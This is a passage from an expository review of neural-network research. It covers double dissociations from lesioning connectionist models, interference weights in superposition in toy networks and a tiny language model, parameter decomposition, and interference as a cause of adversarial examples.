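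The earlier conclusion that large distributed networks show only single dissociations therefore holds only if researchers control for frequency and similar factors. The result also shows a limit of Shallice's test, because researchers can't always rank two kinds of damage on a single scale.

Frequency and irregularity also go together in real languages. Bullinaria cites work by Hare and Elman on how languages change, which found that irregular words tend to disappear or become regular unless people use them often. A psychologist who compares patients on regular and irregular verbs may therefore be unable to separate the effects of frequency and irregularity.

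A much larger crossover is possible if the damage occurs before or during training. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization* (2002), trained one network design on past tenses under three conditions:

| Condition | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections removed before training | 75% | 22% |
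| Regular ending missed 60% of the time during training | 38% | 97% |

The third condition simulated children who have trouble hearing the "-ed" at the end of a verb. It changed only the examples the network learned from and left its connections intact. Ablating a trained model isn't quite the same, but the experiment shows that opposite deficits don't have to come from damage in different places.

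### Two lesion sites in a reading network

PW, a patient with a reading disorder, could read 67% of concrete words, such as "tart", but only 13% of abstract words, such as "fact". Another patient, CAV, could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, produced a similar pair of opposite deficits in a network that used the same units and connections for both kinds of word.

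The network read 40 words, half of them concrete and half abstract. In its direct pathway, 32 letter units fed 10 intermediate units, which fed 98 units that stood for features of a word's meaning. The meaning units also exchanged signals with 10 clean-up units, which pulled an imprecise pattern of activity towards the correct meaning over several steps. A second network, also with 10 intermediate and 10 clean-up units, converted the meaning into speech sounds, represented by 61 units. Plaut and Shallice assumed that concrete words have richer meanings, so they gave concrete words an average of 18.2 features and abstract words 4.7.

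They then removed random connections from one site at a time, and repeated this 50 times for each site and level of severity. Two of the averages are set beside the patients' scores here:

| Case | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of connections from letters to intermediate units removed | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Patient PW | 67% | 13% |
| 70% of connections from meaning to clean-up units removed | 28.4% | 42.7% |
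| Patient CAV | 36% | 55% |

Since each simulated score is an average over 50 random lesions, a few unusually influential connections can't easily explain the crossover. Plaut and Shallice attributed it to how much each kind of word depends on the clean-up units. Abstract words have too few features to engage these units strongly, so they rely more on the direct pathway. Damage to that pathway affects concrete words less because the clean-up units can repair the result. When the clean-up units are badly damaged, concrete words lose this help, while the direct pathway can still handle many abstract words.

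The activity of the undamaged network partly supported this explanation. Concrete words drove most clean-up units close to 0 or 1, whereas abstract words left them nearer to 0.5. But Plaut and Shallice had also expected the direct pathway to organise abstract words by meaning better than concrete ones before any clean-up took place, and they found the opposite. The advantage for abstract words also appeared only after severe damage. Removing 40% or less of the connections to or from the clean-up units produced no significant difference between the two kinds of word.

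In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) used this network to argue that a double dissociation doesn't require separate modules. Bullinaria accepted the simulation but thought the disagreement was mostly about what to call a module. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a module is innate, hard-wired and closed to information from the rest of the mind. Coltheart's definition requires none of these properties. Bullinaria suggested that everyone should describe their models and avoid the word "module".

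This reply is fair for the average results. The two lesion sites have different functions, as the double dissociation suggests. But it would be wrong to call one the system for abstract words and the other the system for concrete words, because both process every word.

*Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) reports that random damage at either of Plaut's two sites could impair abstract words more than concrete words, or the reverse. Lesions to the direct pathway usually impaired abstract words more, but some impaired concrete words more. Two patients could therefore have opposite deficits after damage to the same site, and a better definition of "module" wouldn't solve this problem.

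Malharin and colleagues looked for the same effect in a simpler network that had only letter units, connected directly to meaning units, and meaning units, connected to each other. They trained 10 versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made 10 copies of each version, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections. Damage to the connections between letter and meaning units usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the reverse. Damage to the connections among meaning units almost always impaired concrete words more.

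Their evidence for a double dissociation at a single site is weaker than it sounds, because they counted any copy with a larger error on concrete words as a case of the reverse deficit, however small the difference. They measured error as the distance between the network's output and the correct meaning. The consistent result for the connections among meaning units is more informative, because it suggests that those connections had become partly specialised even though the network had no dedicated clean-up units.

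### Extreme cases after equal damage

If lesions at one site vary this much, researchers could find a double dissociation just by examining enough of them. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, tested this idea with a network of 200 hidden units that produced the plurals and past tenses of English words. They lesioned one trained network 1,065 times, each time starting from the intact version and removing a different random 3% of its connections. The damaged networks therefore differed only in which connections they had lost.

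For each type of word, the scores formed a skewed bell curve. Most lesions caused moderate impairment, but some left irregular nouns nearly intact while badly impairing regular verbs, and others did the reverse. A few lesions raised a score above the undamaged network's. Juola and Plunkett concluded that some double dissociations are just cases from the tails of such a distribution. Neurologists see many patients with unremarkable mixtures of symptoms but write up the rare striking ones.

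A rough calculation shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose the gap between a lesioned network's scores on two tasks is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Among 1,065 lesions, the most extreme case in each direction will typically have a gap of more than 30 points. Together, those two cases would look like good evidence for separate systems.

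Some of the spread in Juola and Plunkett's experiment probably came from testing only 26 irregular nouns, of which the undamaged network got 20 right. If each of the 26 had an independent 70% chance of surviving a lesion, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. For the 2,254 regular nouns, it would be only 1 point. The verb comparison used more irregular items, 122, and one of the two extremes was rare, with few lesions leaving irregular verbs much better preserved than regular ones.

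The network was also unusually fragile. Juola and Plunkett lesioned it at the earliest point in training when it had seen every word, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage then. On Bullinaria's account, many items would still have been close to the threshold for a correct answer. Juola and Plunkett did not measure contribution ratios, so some of their extreme cases may be small-network artefacts. Their argument about selection doesn't depend on this, because two cases from opposite ends of the spread are not evidence of separate parts, whatever causes the spread.

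### When separate parts remain the better explanation

The simulations suggest that researchers should look at the whole distribution of lesion effects before drawing conclusions from a striking pair of opposite deficits. If lesions at one site impair abstract words more on average, and lesions at another impair concrete words more, the two sites contribute to the two tasks to different degrees. Plaut and Shallice's averages support this kind of conclusion. If both deficits come from opposite tails of a single distribution, as in Juola and Plunkett's experiment, they show only that the effects of damage vary.

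Anyone claiming that a network has separate parts also needs to compare it with networks that have learned the same task without those parts. Bullinaria and Chater (1996) noted that double dissociations in small distributed networks typically disappear in larger ones, and that even some single dissociations are hard to explain with distributed networks.

Two patients show a double dissociation in reading aloud. KT could read every regular word and invented word in a test but only 47% of irregular words. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. After damage, Bullinaria's single-route reading networks reproduced KT's disorder, including the tendency to pronounce irregular words as if they were regular, but they could not reproduce WB's.

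This failure is a reason to suspect that people have more than one route for reading, although a different single-route network might still succeed. The evidence comes mainly from WB's deficit, a single dissociation, rather than from the contrast between the two patients. Chater also saw WB's kind of deficit as a challenge for some network models of reading, and thought researchers should judge each such case on its merits, alongside evidence from experiments and simulations.

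## How can a trained model contain strong connections that serve no purpose?

Researchers use lesion experiments to infer how a network works from what it does after damage. They can also read an artificial network's connections directly, since every weight in it is a known number. Research on virtual weights, the effective connections between features, shows that a connection's size often doesn't indicate how much it matters. Some of the largest virtual weights in a trained model have almost no effect on its output, and the little effect they have makes its predictions worse.

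### How overlapping features produce overlapping weights

Suppose a network has 100 features at one layer and 100 at the next, and each feature should activate only its own counterpart. With 100 dimensions between the layers, every feature could have a separate direction. The 100 connections between counterparts would then have strength 1, and the other 9,900 would be zero.

If the signals have only 20 dimensions to pass through, the network can't set the 10,000 connections independently. Each connection is a virtual weight, the dot product of the direction one feature writes to and the direction another feature reads from. Changing a direction to correct one weight also changes every other weight that uses it. So when features are in superposition, the weights between them are too.

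We can calculate the minimum interference this causes in a simple case. Suppose n features share m dimensions, and each feature writes to and reads from the same unit vector, so that it passes through at full strength. Then the sum of the squared unwanted weights out of each feature, averaged over the features, is at least n/m − 1. In the pentagon, this minimum is 5/2 − 1 = 1.5, which equals the total squared error without a ReLU. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the minimum is 4, spread over 99 unwanted weights, so their root-mean-square size is at least 0.2. Some can be close to zero if others are much larger.

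Training tends to put the overlap between features where it adds little to the loss, and unwanted weights there can be very large. Olah and colleagues trained a toy network on two sets of 100 features. Two features were active at a time, always from the same set. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. This is probably because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a negative weight raises the loss only when both features it connects are active, which never happens between sets.

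### Real and interference weights in a toy model

Elhage and colleagues had used their toy network to study how features share dimensions. In 2025 Olah and colleagues used the same kind of network to study the connections. It computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where x holds 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs, W compresses them into 20 dimensions, and Wᵀ expands them again. The virtual weights are the entries of U = WᵀW, and the task requires only the 100 on the diagonal, which connect each feature to itself.

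Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of interference. The first splits each observed weight into an ideal part and an interference part:

U = U(ideal) + U(interference).

The ideal weights are those that training would produce if it could adjust every virtual weight separately. The second definition asks what happens to the loss L when a researcher ablates one weight:

ΔL(Uᵢⱼ) = L without Uᵢⱼ − L with Uᵢⱼ.

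A weight is real if removing it raises the loss, and interference if the loss stays the same or falls.

The two definitions can give different results for the same weight. If a feature's connection to itself has a weight of 0.7 but would ideally have a weight of 1, the difference of −0.3 is interference under the first definition, while the whole weight is real under the second. The first definition is also harder to apply, because retraining the expanded network could give it connections that the original never represented, or put new features into superposition. Olah and colleagues mostly used the second definition in their experiments.

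Olah and colleagues then trained the same network again from a different random seed, which changed its initial weights and training examples, and plotted the two sets of virtual weights against each other. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The task determines which real connections a network needs, while the interference depends on how the features happen to be arranged. They had stopped training early because this made the results look more like those from language models. When they trained for longer, the real weights agreed perfectly across the two networks, but the interference weights still didn't agree.

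Agreement across seeds is therefore useful evidence that a weight is real, but it isn't a reliable test on its own. In some of the other toy settings that Olah and colleagues tried, both networks arranged the features the same way, so the interference would match too. In others, the networks used very different weights. The comparison also requires researchers to know which features in the two networks correspond. This is easy in the toy model, where the features are the inputs, but matching features between language models is a separate problem.

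### When size doesn't separate them

Some interference weights are as large as useful ones, so ignoring small weights doesn't remove all the interference. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) found an example in a one-layer language model. One feature responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and some of its connections to irrelevant tokens were as large as some of its connections to plausible base64 tokens.

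Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with a second toy network, which had to approximate the function

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

for 128 features, using only 16 dimensions. The matrix A contained the true connections. They lay in 8 blocks of 16 features, and about a tenth of the possible connections within each block were present. So only about 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights had a true counterpart, and in the trained network the real weights and the interference weights overlapped strongly in size. The authors had to search for settings that produced this pattern together with a realistic comparison between seeds, and found none where it lasted until training had converged. They also asked readers to treat all their results with low confidence.

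In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) replicated the second toy network but froze the matrix that compresses the features, because this reproduced the original pattern more consistently. They objected that removing one weight at a time ignores how weights act together.

Arora and colleagues trained a ranking of the weights so that the network would have a low loss however many of the top-ranked weights it kept, rather than testing weights one at a time. Some of these subsets had a lower loss than the full trained network. This supports the idea that interference weights are harmful as a group, at least in the toy model.

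### A language model rewritten as virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on real text, about 98 million tokens of English and computer code. The model had 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Its single layer had four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons.

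Turner and colleagues left out the normalisation steps that most transformers apply to the residual stream. Normalisation rescales the activity by an amount that depends on the input, so without it the strength of each connection is a fixed product of matrices. They also replaced the MLP, because a single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated properties. In its place they used a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the MLP's output using a larger set of features (4,096 in this case), few of which are active at once. They added the transcoder's remaining error back as a separate term, so the rewritten model gave exactly the same outputs as the original.

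The inputs to the rewritten model are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text, 5,120 in all. Every possible pair of endpoints has its own weight, and the pairs that involve attention have one for each head:

| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Output logits | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position | Transcoder features | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder features | Output logits | 16.8 million |
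| Token or position attended to | Output logits | 83.9 million |
| Token or position attended to | Transcoder features | 83.9 million |
| Token or position attending | Token or position attended to | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The rewritten model can't do anything new, because the original model's 2.9 million parameters, together with the transcoder, determine all of its weights. Ablating a single virtual weight therefore shows what that connection contributes, but no edit to the original model's parameters would remove that connection and leave the rest unchanged.

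### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of these weights. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. Helpfulness, as in the second definition from the toy model, is how much the average loss rises when they remove the weight, so it is negative if the loss falls.

They estimated effectiveness as

½ E[Var_p(a)] = ½ E[aᵀFa], where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

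Here a lists how much the weight adds to each logit, p lists the model's output probabilities, and E is an average over the text. Var_p(a) is the variance of the additions when each token counts in proportion to its probability. If a weight raises every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero, as it should be, because the probabilities don't change. F is the Fisher information matrix. The whole expression approximates the KL divergence, which measures how much the output distributions with and without the weight differ. Like the loss, it is measured in nats.

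The formula is simpler for a weight w that affects only one logit, j. If s is the activity of the weight's source, the weight adds sw to that logit, and its effectiveness is

½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)].

A large weight can therefore have a small effect. Suppose one weight adds 2 to the logit of a token whose probability is 0.0001, and another adds 1 to the logit of a token whose probability is 0.3. On those inputs, the first weight's score is about 0.0002 and the second's is 0.105, so the smaller weight has about 500 times the effect.

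The helpfulness of a weight to a single logit also has an exact formula:

E[log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·c],

where c is 1 if token j is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. In the case of the token with probability 0.3, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 when that token is correct and lowers it by 0.21 when it isn't. The weight is therefore helpful on average if the token is correct more than 21% of the time. Most weights help in some contexts and do harm in others, so Turner and colleagues needed up to a billion tokens of text to tell whether a weight was helpful overall.

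The same formula shows why training can leave a large harmful weight in place. If the token with probability 0.0001 is never correct, removing the weight that adds 2 to its logit lowers the loss by only about 0.00009 per prediction. Such a small gain puts little pressure on training to correct the weight, especially if the correction would disturb useful weights that share the same dimensions.

Calculating helpfulness takes a lot of compute for weights that don't lead directly to the logits. Turner and colleagues therefore measured effectiveness for all 331 million weights but helpfulness only for selected ones.

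### The largest weight from "IN"

The model processes "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter, as several tokens, and after "IN" it correctly predicts "E". The logits at that point are the sum of a direct contribution from the current token and its position, a contribution from attention and one from the MLP. The direct contribution is highest for "Mrs", the one from attention for "ely" and the one from the MLP for "ATION". "E" has the highest total because all three contributions raise it fairly strongly, while each is highest for a different token.

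The largest virtual weight from "IN" to the logits raises the logit of "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this strong connection has no use in training, and whenever it changes the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It does little damage because other contributions keep the probability of "utions" very low. The weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

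When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped far down the list. "T" came first and "E" rose to second place, and "T" does follow "IN" more often than "E" does. The other top weights also led to plausible endings in capital letters. "IN" and "utions" are both tokens in the model's vocabulary, so an imperfect transcoder can't be responsible for the connection between them.

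The measurements show that the weight is harmful, but not what caused it. Turner and colleagues infer that it comes from weight superposition, because there would have been no reason for training to make the weight large if it could have been adjusted alone. That is the most likely explanation, given that thousands of tokens share 256 dimensions. However, the model was still improving when training stopped, so longer training might have reduced some of the harmful weights.

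### Which large weights are useful

The largest weights are sometimes the right ones to look at. One feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights raise the logits of the Chinese full stop and of byte tokens that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights lower the logits of fragments such as "fran". The largest weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the list.

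Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights raise the logits of tokens in Arabic script. These weights are harmful, though they have little effect. Sorting the feature's weights by effectiveness moves them lower in the ranking, but some of its quite effective weights are also harmful. So a weight can have a noticeable effect on the output and still be interference.

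To see whether this holds more widely, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from across the model, deliberately including many of the most effective ones. The least effective weights were barely helpful or harmful, and those in the middle of the range were a mix of both. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and in each of the six families the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Size did not separate helpful weights from harmful ones as consistently.

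This pattern makes sense because a harmful weight with a large effect would raise the loss a lot, so training would correct it. Very high effectiveness is therefore a good sign that a weight is useful, but middling effectiveness doesn't show whether a weight belongs to a circuit.

### How much the model can lose

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats, which lowers that probability by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more.

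But 15% of 331 million is about 50 million weights, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1%, which roughly matches the original's size, made the model perform much worse.

A better measure than effectiveness would not necessarily help. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. Many of the positive values were indistinguishable from zero, but the clearly helpful weights still made up tens of percent of the sample. Keeping every helpful weight would mean keeping tens of millions.

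That standard is stricter than most purposes require, because a small share of the weights provides most of the benefit. Turner and colleagues estimated that the most helpful 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness in the sample, and that 13.6% account for 99%. Even 2.43% is about 8 million weights, more than twice the number of parameters in the original. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so the objection that Arora and colleagues raised about the toy model applies to them, but not to the pruning experiment, which removed the weights together.

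### Are the units wrong?

Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference isn't enough to produce a simple description of their model. They attribute this to the basis, the units between which they measured connections. Helpfulness measures almost directly whether a weight is useful, but selecting weights by it still leaves too many, so a better way of scoring the same weights is unlikely to leave far fewer.

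The same model can have many connections when described in one set of units and few in another. Suppose 500 tokens can end a word and 1,000 can begin one, and the model has learned that any word-ending token may precede any word-beginning token. This rule takes 500,000 weights if the connections run directly between tokens, and all of them are helpful. If the units included "ends a word" and "begins a word", it would take 1,500 weights to link the tokens to the two categories and one more to link the categories. The simple rule is hard to see in the 500,000 weights between tokens, even though none of them are interference.

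Several of the transcoder's features also responded to more than one property, and the attention heads probably combine several functions. The evidence that the basis is the problem is still indirect, because nobody has found a set of units in which this model becomes simple. The model may instead rely on millions of small, separate regularities.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that each do something specific, and uses those parts as the units of analysis instead of tokens, features or heads. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that it is natural to look for a network's mechanisms in its weights because training puts them there.

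The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, required the parts to add up to the original weights and only a few of them to be active on any input. It was slow and sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the approach more practical and better at recovering known mechanisms in toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

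Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads the activity along one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that share dimensions. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in the text, from 0 to 1. Where the estimate is 0, removing the subcomponent fully or partly should not change the model's output.

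This has to hold for every combination of unimportant subcomponents. Suppose one subcomponent raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. Without this rule, a decomposition could have a separate part for every training example and reproduce the model's outputs perfectly, yet reveal nothing about how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues can't test every combination, so they try random ones and search for those that change the output most.

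About 10,000 subcomponents ended up in use across the model, and an average of 205 were important at any one position. Most responded to recognisable kinds of text. In the attention layers, they typically spanned several heads, which fits the suspicion that single heads are poor units of analysis. The subcomponents with an importance above zero don't capture everything the model does. When it ran on only those, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

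Interference remains a problem with these subcomponents. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, a drastic change. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition would resist such searches for longer. But they don't want it to resist them completely, because a search can exploit random interference in circuits that the input doesn't use. Requiring complete resistance could therefore rule out a description that is good for almost every practical purpose. Turner and colleagues also expect the virtual weights between subcomponents to include interference.

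The subcomponents also depend on the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different seeds and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.48 for the directions the subcomponents write to and 0.52 for those they read from, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way on the same model scored 0.81. The disagreement comes from the method, because the network stayed the same across seeds, unlike in the toy experiment by Olah and colleagues. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case disagreement wouldn't show that a particular subcomponent is spurious.

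Olah and colleagues doubt an assumption behind parameter decomposition, that a network's weights are the sum of the weights of its mechanisms. Suppose a network doubles two features that are never active together, and stores them in a single dimension, one as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers. One weight of 2 doubles both. If each mechanism contributed its own weight of 2, the sum would be 4 instead of 2. One could call the shared weight a single mechanism, but Olah and colleagues think this is less natural when features only partly share weights, as in their second toy network.

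Parameter decomposition has recovered known mechanisms from toy models with features in superposition. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that nobody has tested whether it separates circuits from interference in a network where both are known. The second toy network would be a good test, since the matrix A specifies which connections are real.

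## Is interference ever part of how the model works?

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a network can arrange correlated features so that the interference between them improves its output. Features of real text are often correlated. For example, an article that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December. The usual account, which treats interference as noise that a network tolerates and partly filters out, comes mainly from toy networks whose features occur independently.

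### How an overlap can help

Suppose a network has to store "December" and "Christmas" in a single dimension and then recover both. Each word is present (1) or absent (0), and each appears in 100 of every 1,000 articles.

The network could give the words opposite directions, with weights of 1 and −1. If only one word is present, its reading is 1 and the other word's is −1, which a ReLU turns into 0, so both readings are correct. If both are present, they cancel out and both readings are 0. The network could instead give both words the same direction, with a weight of 0.707 each. Each word then adds 0.5 to its own reading and 0.5 to the other's. Both readings are correct if both words are present, but if only one is present, both readings are 0.5.

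Which arrangement is better depends on how often the words occur together. The table gives the total squared error per 1,000 articles:

| Arrangement | Independent words (both in 10 articles, one alone in 180) | Correlated words (both in 90 articles, one alone in 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions, with a ReLU | 20 | 180 |
| Same direction | 90 | 10 |
| Only "December" stored | 100 | 100 |

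In the shared arrangement, the virtual weight from "December" to "Christmas" is 0.5, and whether it is useful or harmful depends on the data. If the words are correlated, deleting the weight raises the total error by 20, because "Christmas" loses half its reading in the 90 articles that contain both words. If they are independent, deleting it lowers the error by 20, because the weight mostly produced false readings.

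Prieto and colleagues use "interference" for any effect that one feature has on the reading of another, whether or not it helps. Under the definition that Olah and colleagues mostly used, a weight that lowers the loss isn't an interference weight, even if it comes from an overlap. So part of the disagreement is about what the word means. Under either definition, two features can share dimensions without the connection between them being a mistake.

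### Overlap between real words

To test this on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues built Bag-of-Words Superposition, or BOWS. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each training example listed which of these words appeared in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The same kind of network as in the earlier toy models compressed this list into far fewer dimensions and then reconstructed it. The features are known because they are the words, but their correlations come from real text.

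The reconstruction of word i is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ),

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present, wᵢ is its direction and bᵢ is a bias. The first term is the word's own contribution, and the sum is the contribution of all the other words. If the data vary along no more directions than the network has dimensions, a network without the ReLU can make that sum equal (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ (measuring each feature from its average), which is exactly what the first term lacks. In the example above, this would happen if "December" and "Christmas" always appeared together. Real text only approximates this condition, so the network still needs the ReLU and a negative bias to remove the remaining errors.

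Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favours arrangements that rely on shared directions. In the example, the sum is 2 for opposite directions and 1 for the shared direction. More generally, storing d features separately at full strength gives a sum of about d, while relying on shared directions gives a sum of only m, the number of dimensions.

The trained networks fitted this account. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its reading was just 0.2, and adding words such as "December" brought it closer to 1. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas", the other words improved its reconstruction. When the related words appeared without "Christmas", the negative bias and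 the ReLU usually kept its reading at zero.

The evidence from language models is less direct. Other researchers had found that related features form clusters in these models and that the months of the year form a circle. Prieto and colleagues obtained the same shapes in BOWS, where neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones, and in a small transformer. But they trained that transformer to list the words that had appeared so far, not to predict the next one.

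A circle can also arise without any correlation between inputs. When Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers on a clock-like scale, it arranged the numbers in a circle because it used their sines and cosines in the calculation. A circle alone is therefore weak evidence that an overlap is helpful. Removing the overlap between two correlated features and checking whether the loss rises would settle the question for a language model.

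### Can interference cause adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested that interference helps cause such errors.

Their idea is easiest to see with 100 features in 20 dimensions, where the unwanted weights have a typical size of at least 0.2. One other active feature shifts a reading by about 0.2, which a small negative bias can remove. But suppose an attacker changes all 99 other features by 0.05, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative ones. Together these changes add 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99 to the reading, almost as much as the target feature adds when fully active. Ordinary inputs rarely combine this way, so training does little to prevent it.

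Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in both directions with toy networks of this size. They first varied how often the features were active, which changes how much superposition a network learns. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, apart from a dip in vulnerability when the features settled into opposite pairs. They then used adversarial training, which trains networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. This made the networks harder to attack and reduced superposition. In the networks they compared closely, the average overlap between features was about half as large with adversarial training as without it.

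Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is weaker because they could not control its superposition or measure it directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the classifier's activity as a combination of a few features. It reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained classifiers more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Attacked images also activated more features than clean ones, up to 2.8 times as many in the last layer, though a simpler attack barely changed the number in that layer.

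*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used a different measure, which estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread across a sparse autoencoder's features. Adversarial training reduced this number when the task was demanding for the size of the network, but could increase it when the task was simple. If both measures are sound, a network can become more robust without reducing its superposition.

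Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more specific prediction. In a linear network, the overlaps determine which small change to the input best turns one class into another. They calculated this change and found that it was nearly identical to the attacks found by an ordinary search, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. When the network had a dimension for every class, they found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts. Vulnerability also rose when they added classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed, so the result wasn't due only to narrower networks being weaker.

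The same theory explains why an attack on one network often works on another. Correlations in the training data restrict how a network can arrange its features. Separately trained networks arranged their classes differently when the inputs were independent, and 5% of attacks transferred. With strong correlations across all classes, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way and 98% of attacks transferred.

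In this experiment, the networks learned directions at right angles for classes that often occurred together, the opposite of what happened in BOWS. The difference probably comes from the task. In BOWS, one word is evidence for another. Stevinson and colleagues' network had to identify the class with the most evidence, which is harder when classes that are often active together overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also concludes that the effect of correlation depends on the data and the training objective.

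Stevinson and colleagues then attacked image classifiers in which they had narrowed the last layer before the output. An attack that changed the predicted class from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". Across attacks on 10-class networks, the correlation between these side effects and the overlaps in the output layer was 0.89 when the narrowed layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Increasing weight decay had a similar effect to narrowing the layer, reducing the number of dimensions that held most of the activity from 29 to 6 and raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. So weight decay, which encouraged helpful overlaps in BOWS, can also make the side effects of attacks correlate more strongly with the overlaps.

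These results show that interference can be enough to make a network vulnerable, which is all Stevinson and colleagues claim. The results don't show that interference is the main cause in ordinary networks. According to the survey, the classifiers' accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly constant as the layer's width changed. If interference were the main cause, widening the layer should have made the classifiers harder to attack, unless their accuracy was already too low to reveal a difference. Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that superposition may be the primary explanation therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

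### Harmless in training, harmful elsewhere

Training minimises the average loss over the training data, so it can leave in place a harmful weight that rarely does harm on that data. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the logit of a token, which multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4. If the token's probability would otherwise be 0.001%, the weight raises it to about 0.007%, a negligible change. If an unusual input raises the starting probability to 5%, the same weight raises it to about 28%. The large weight from "IN" to "utions" in the one-layer language model could have a similar effect if the other contributions stopped keeping "utions" improbable.

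Some weights have no effect in training because the features they connect never occur together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* cites an earlier finding that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, went unused across millions of tokens for this reason. The loss on those tokens doesn't depend on what such a weight would do if both features occurred together. Gorton and Lewis informally describe ordinary training as keeping average interference low, and adversarial training as also having to limit worst-case interference.

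### Two meanings of function

Whether a weight like this has a function depends on what "function" means, which philosophers of biology have debated since the 1970s. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that a part's function helps explain what the whole system does. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping explains how blood circulates. On this view, a function needn't explain why the part is there. Cummins imagines that a stone fell onto a mosaic when a building collapsed, and local people have used it as a sundial ever since. The stone's function is to show the time, even though it landed there by accident.

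Cummins also pointed out that a part can have a function without being necessary. A person's left kidney removes waste from the blood, even though the right kidney could normally do this alone. Similarly, a network component can have a function even if ablating it changes nothing.

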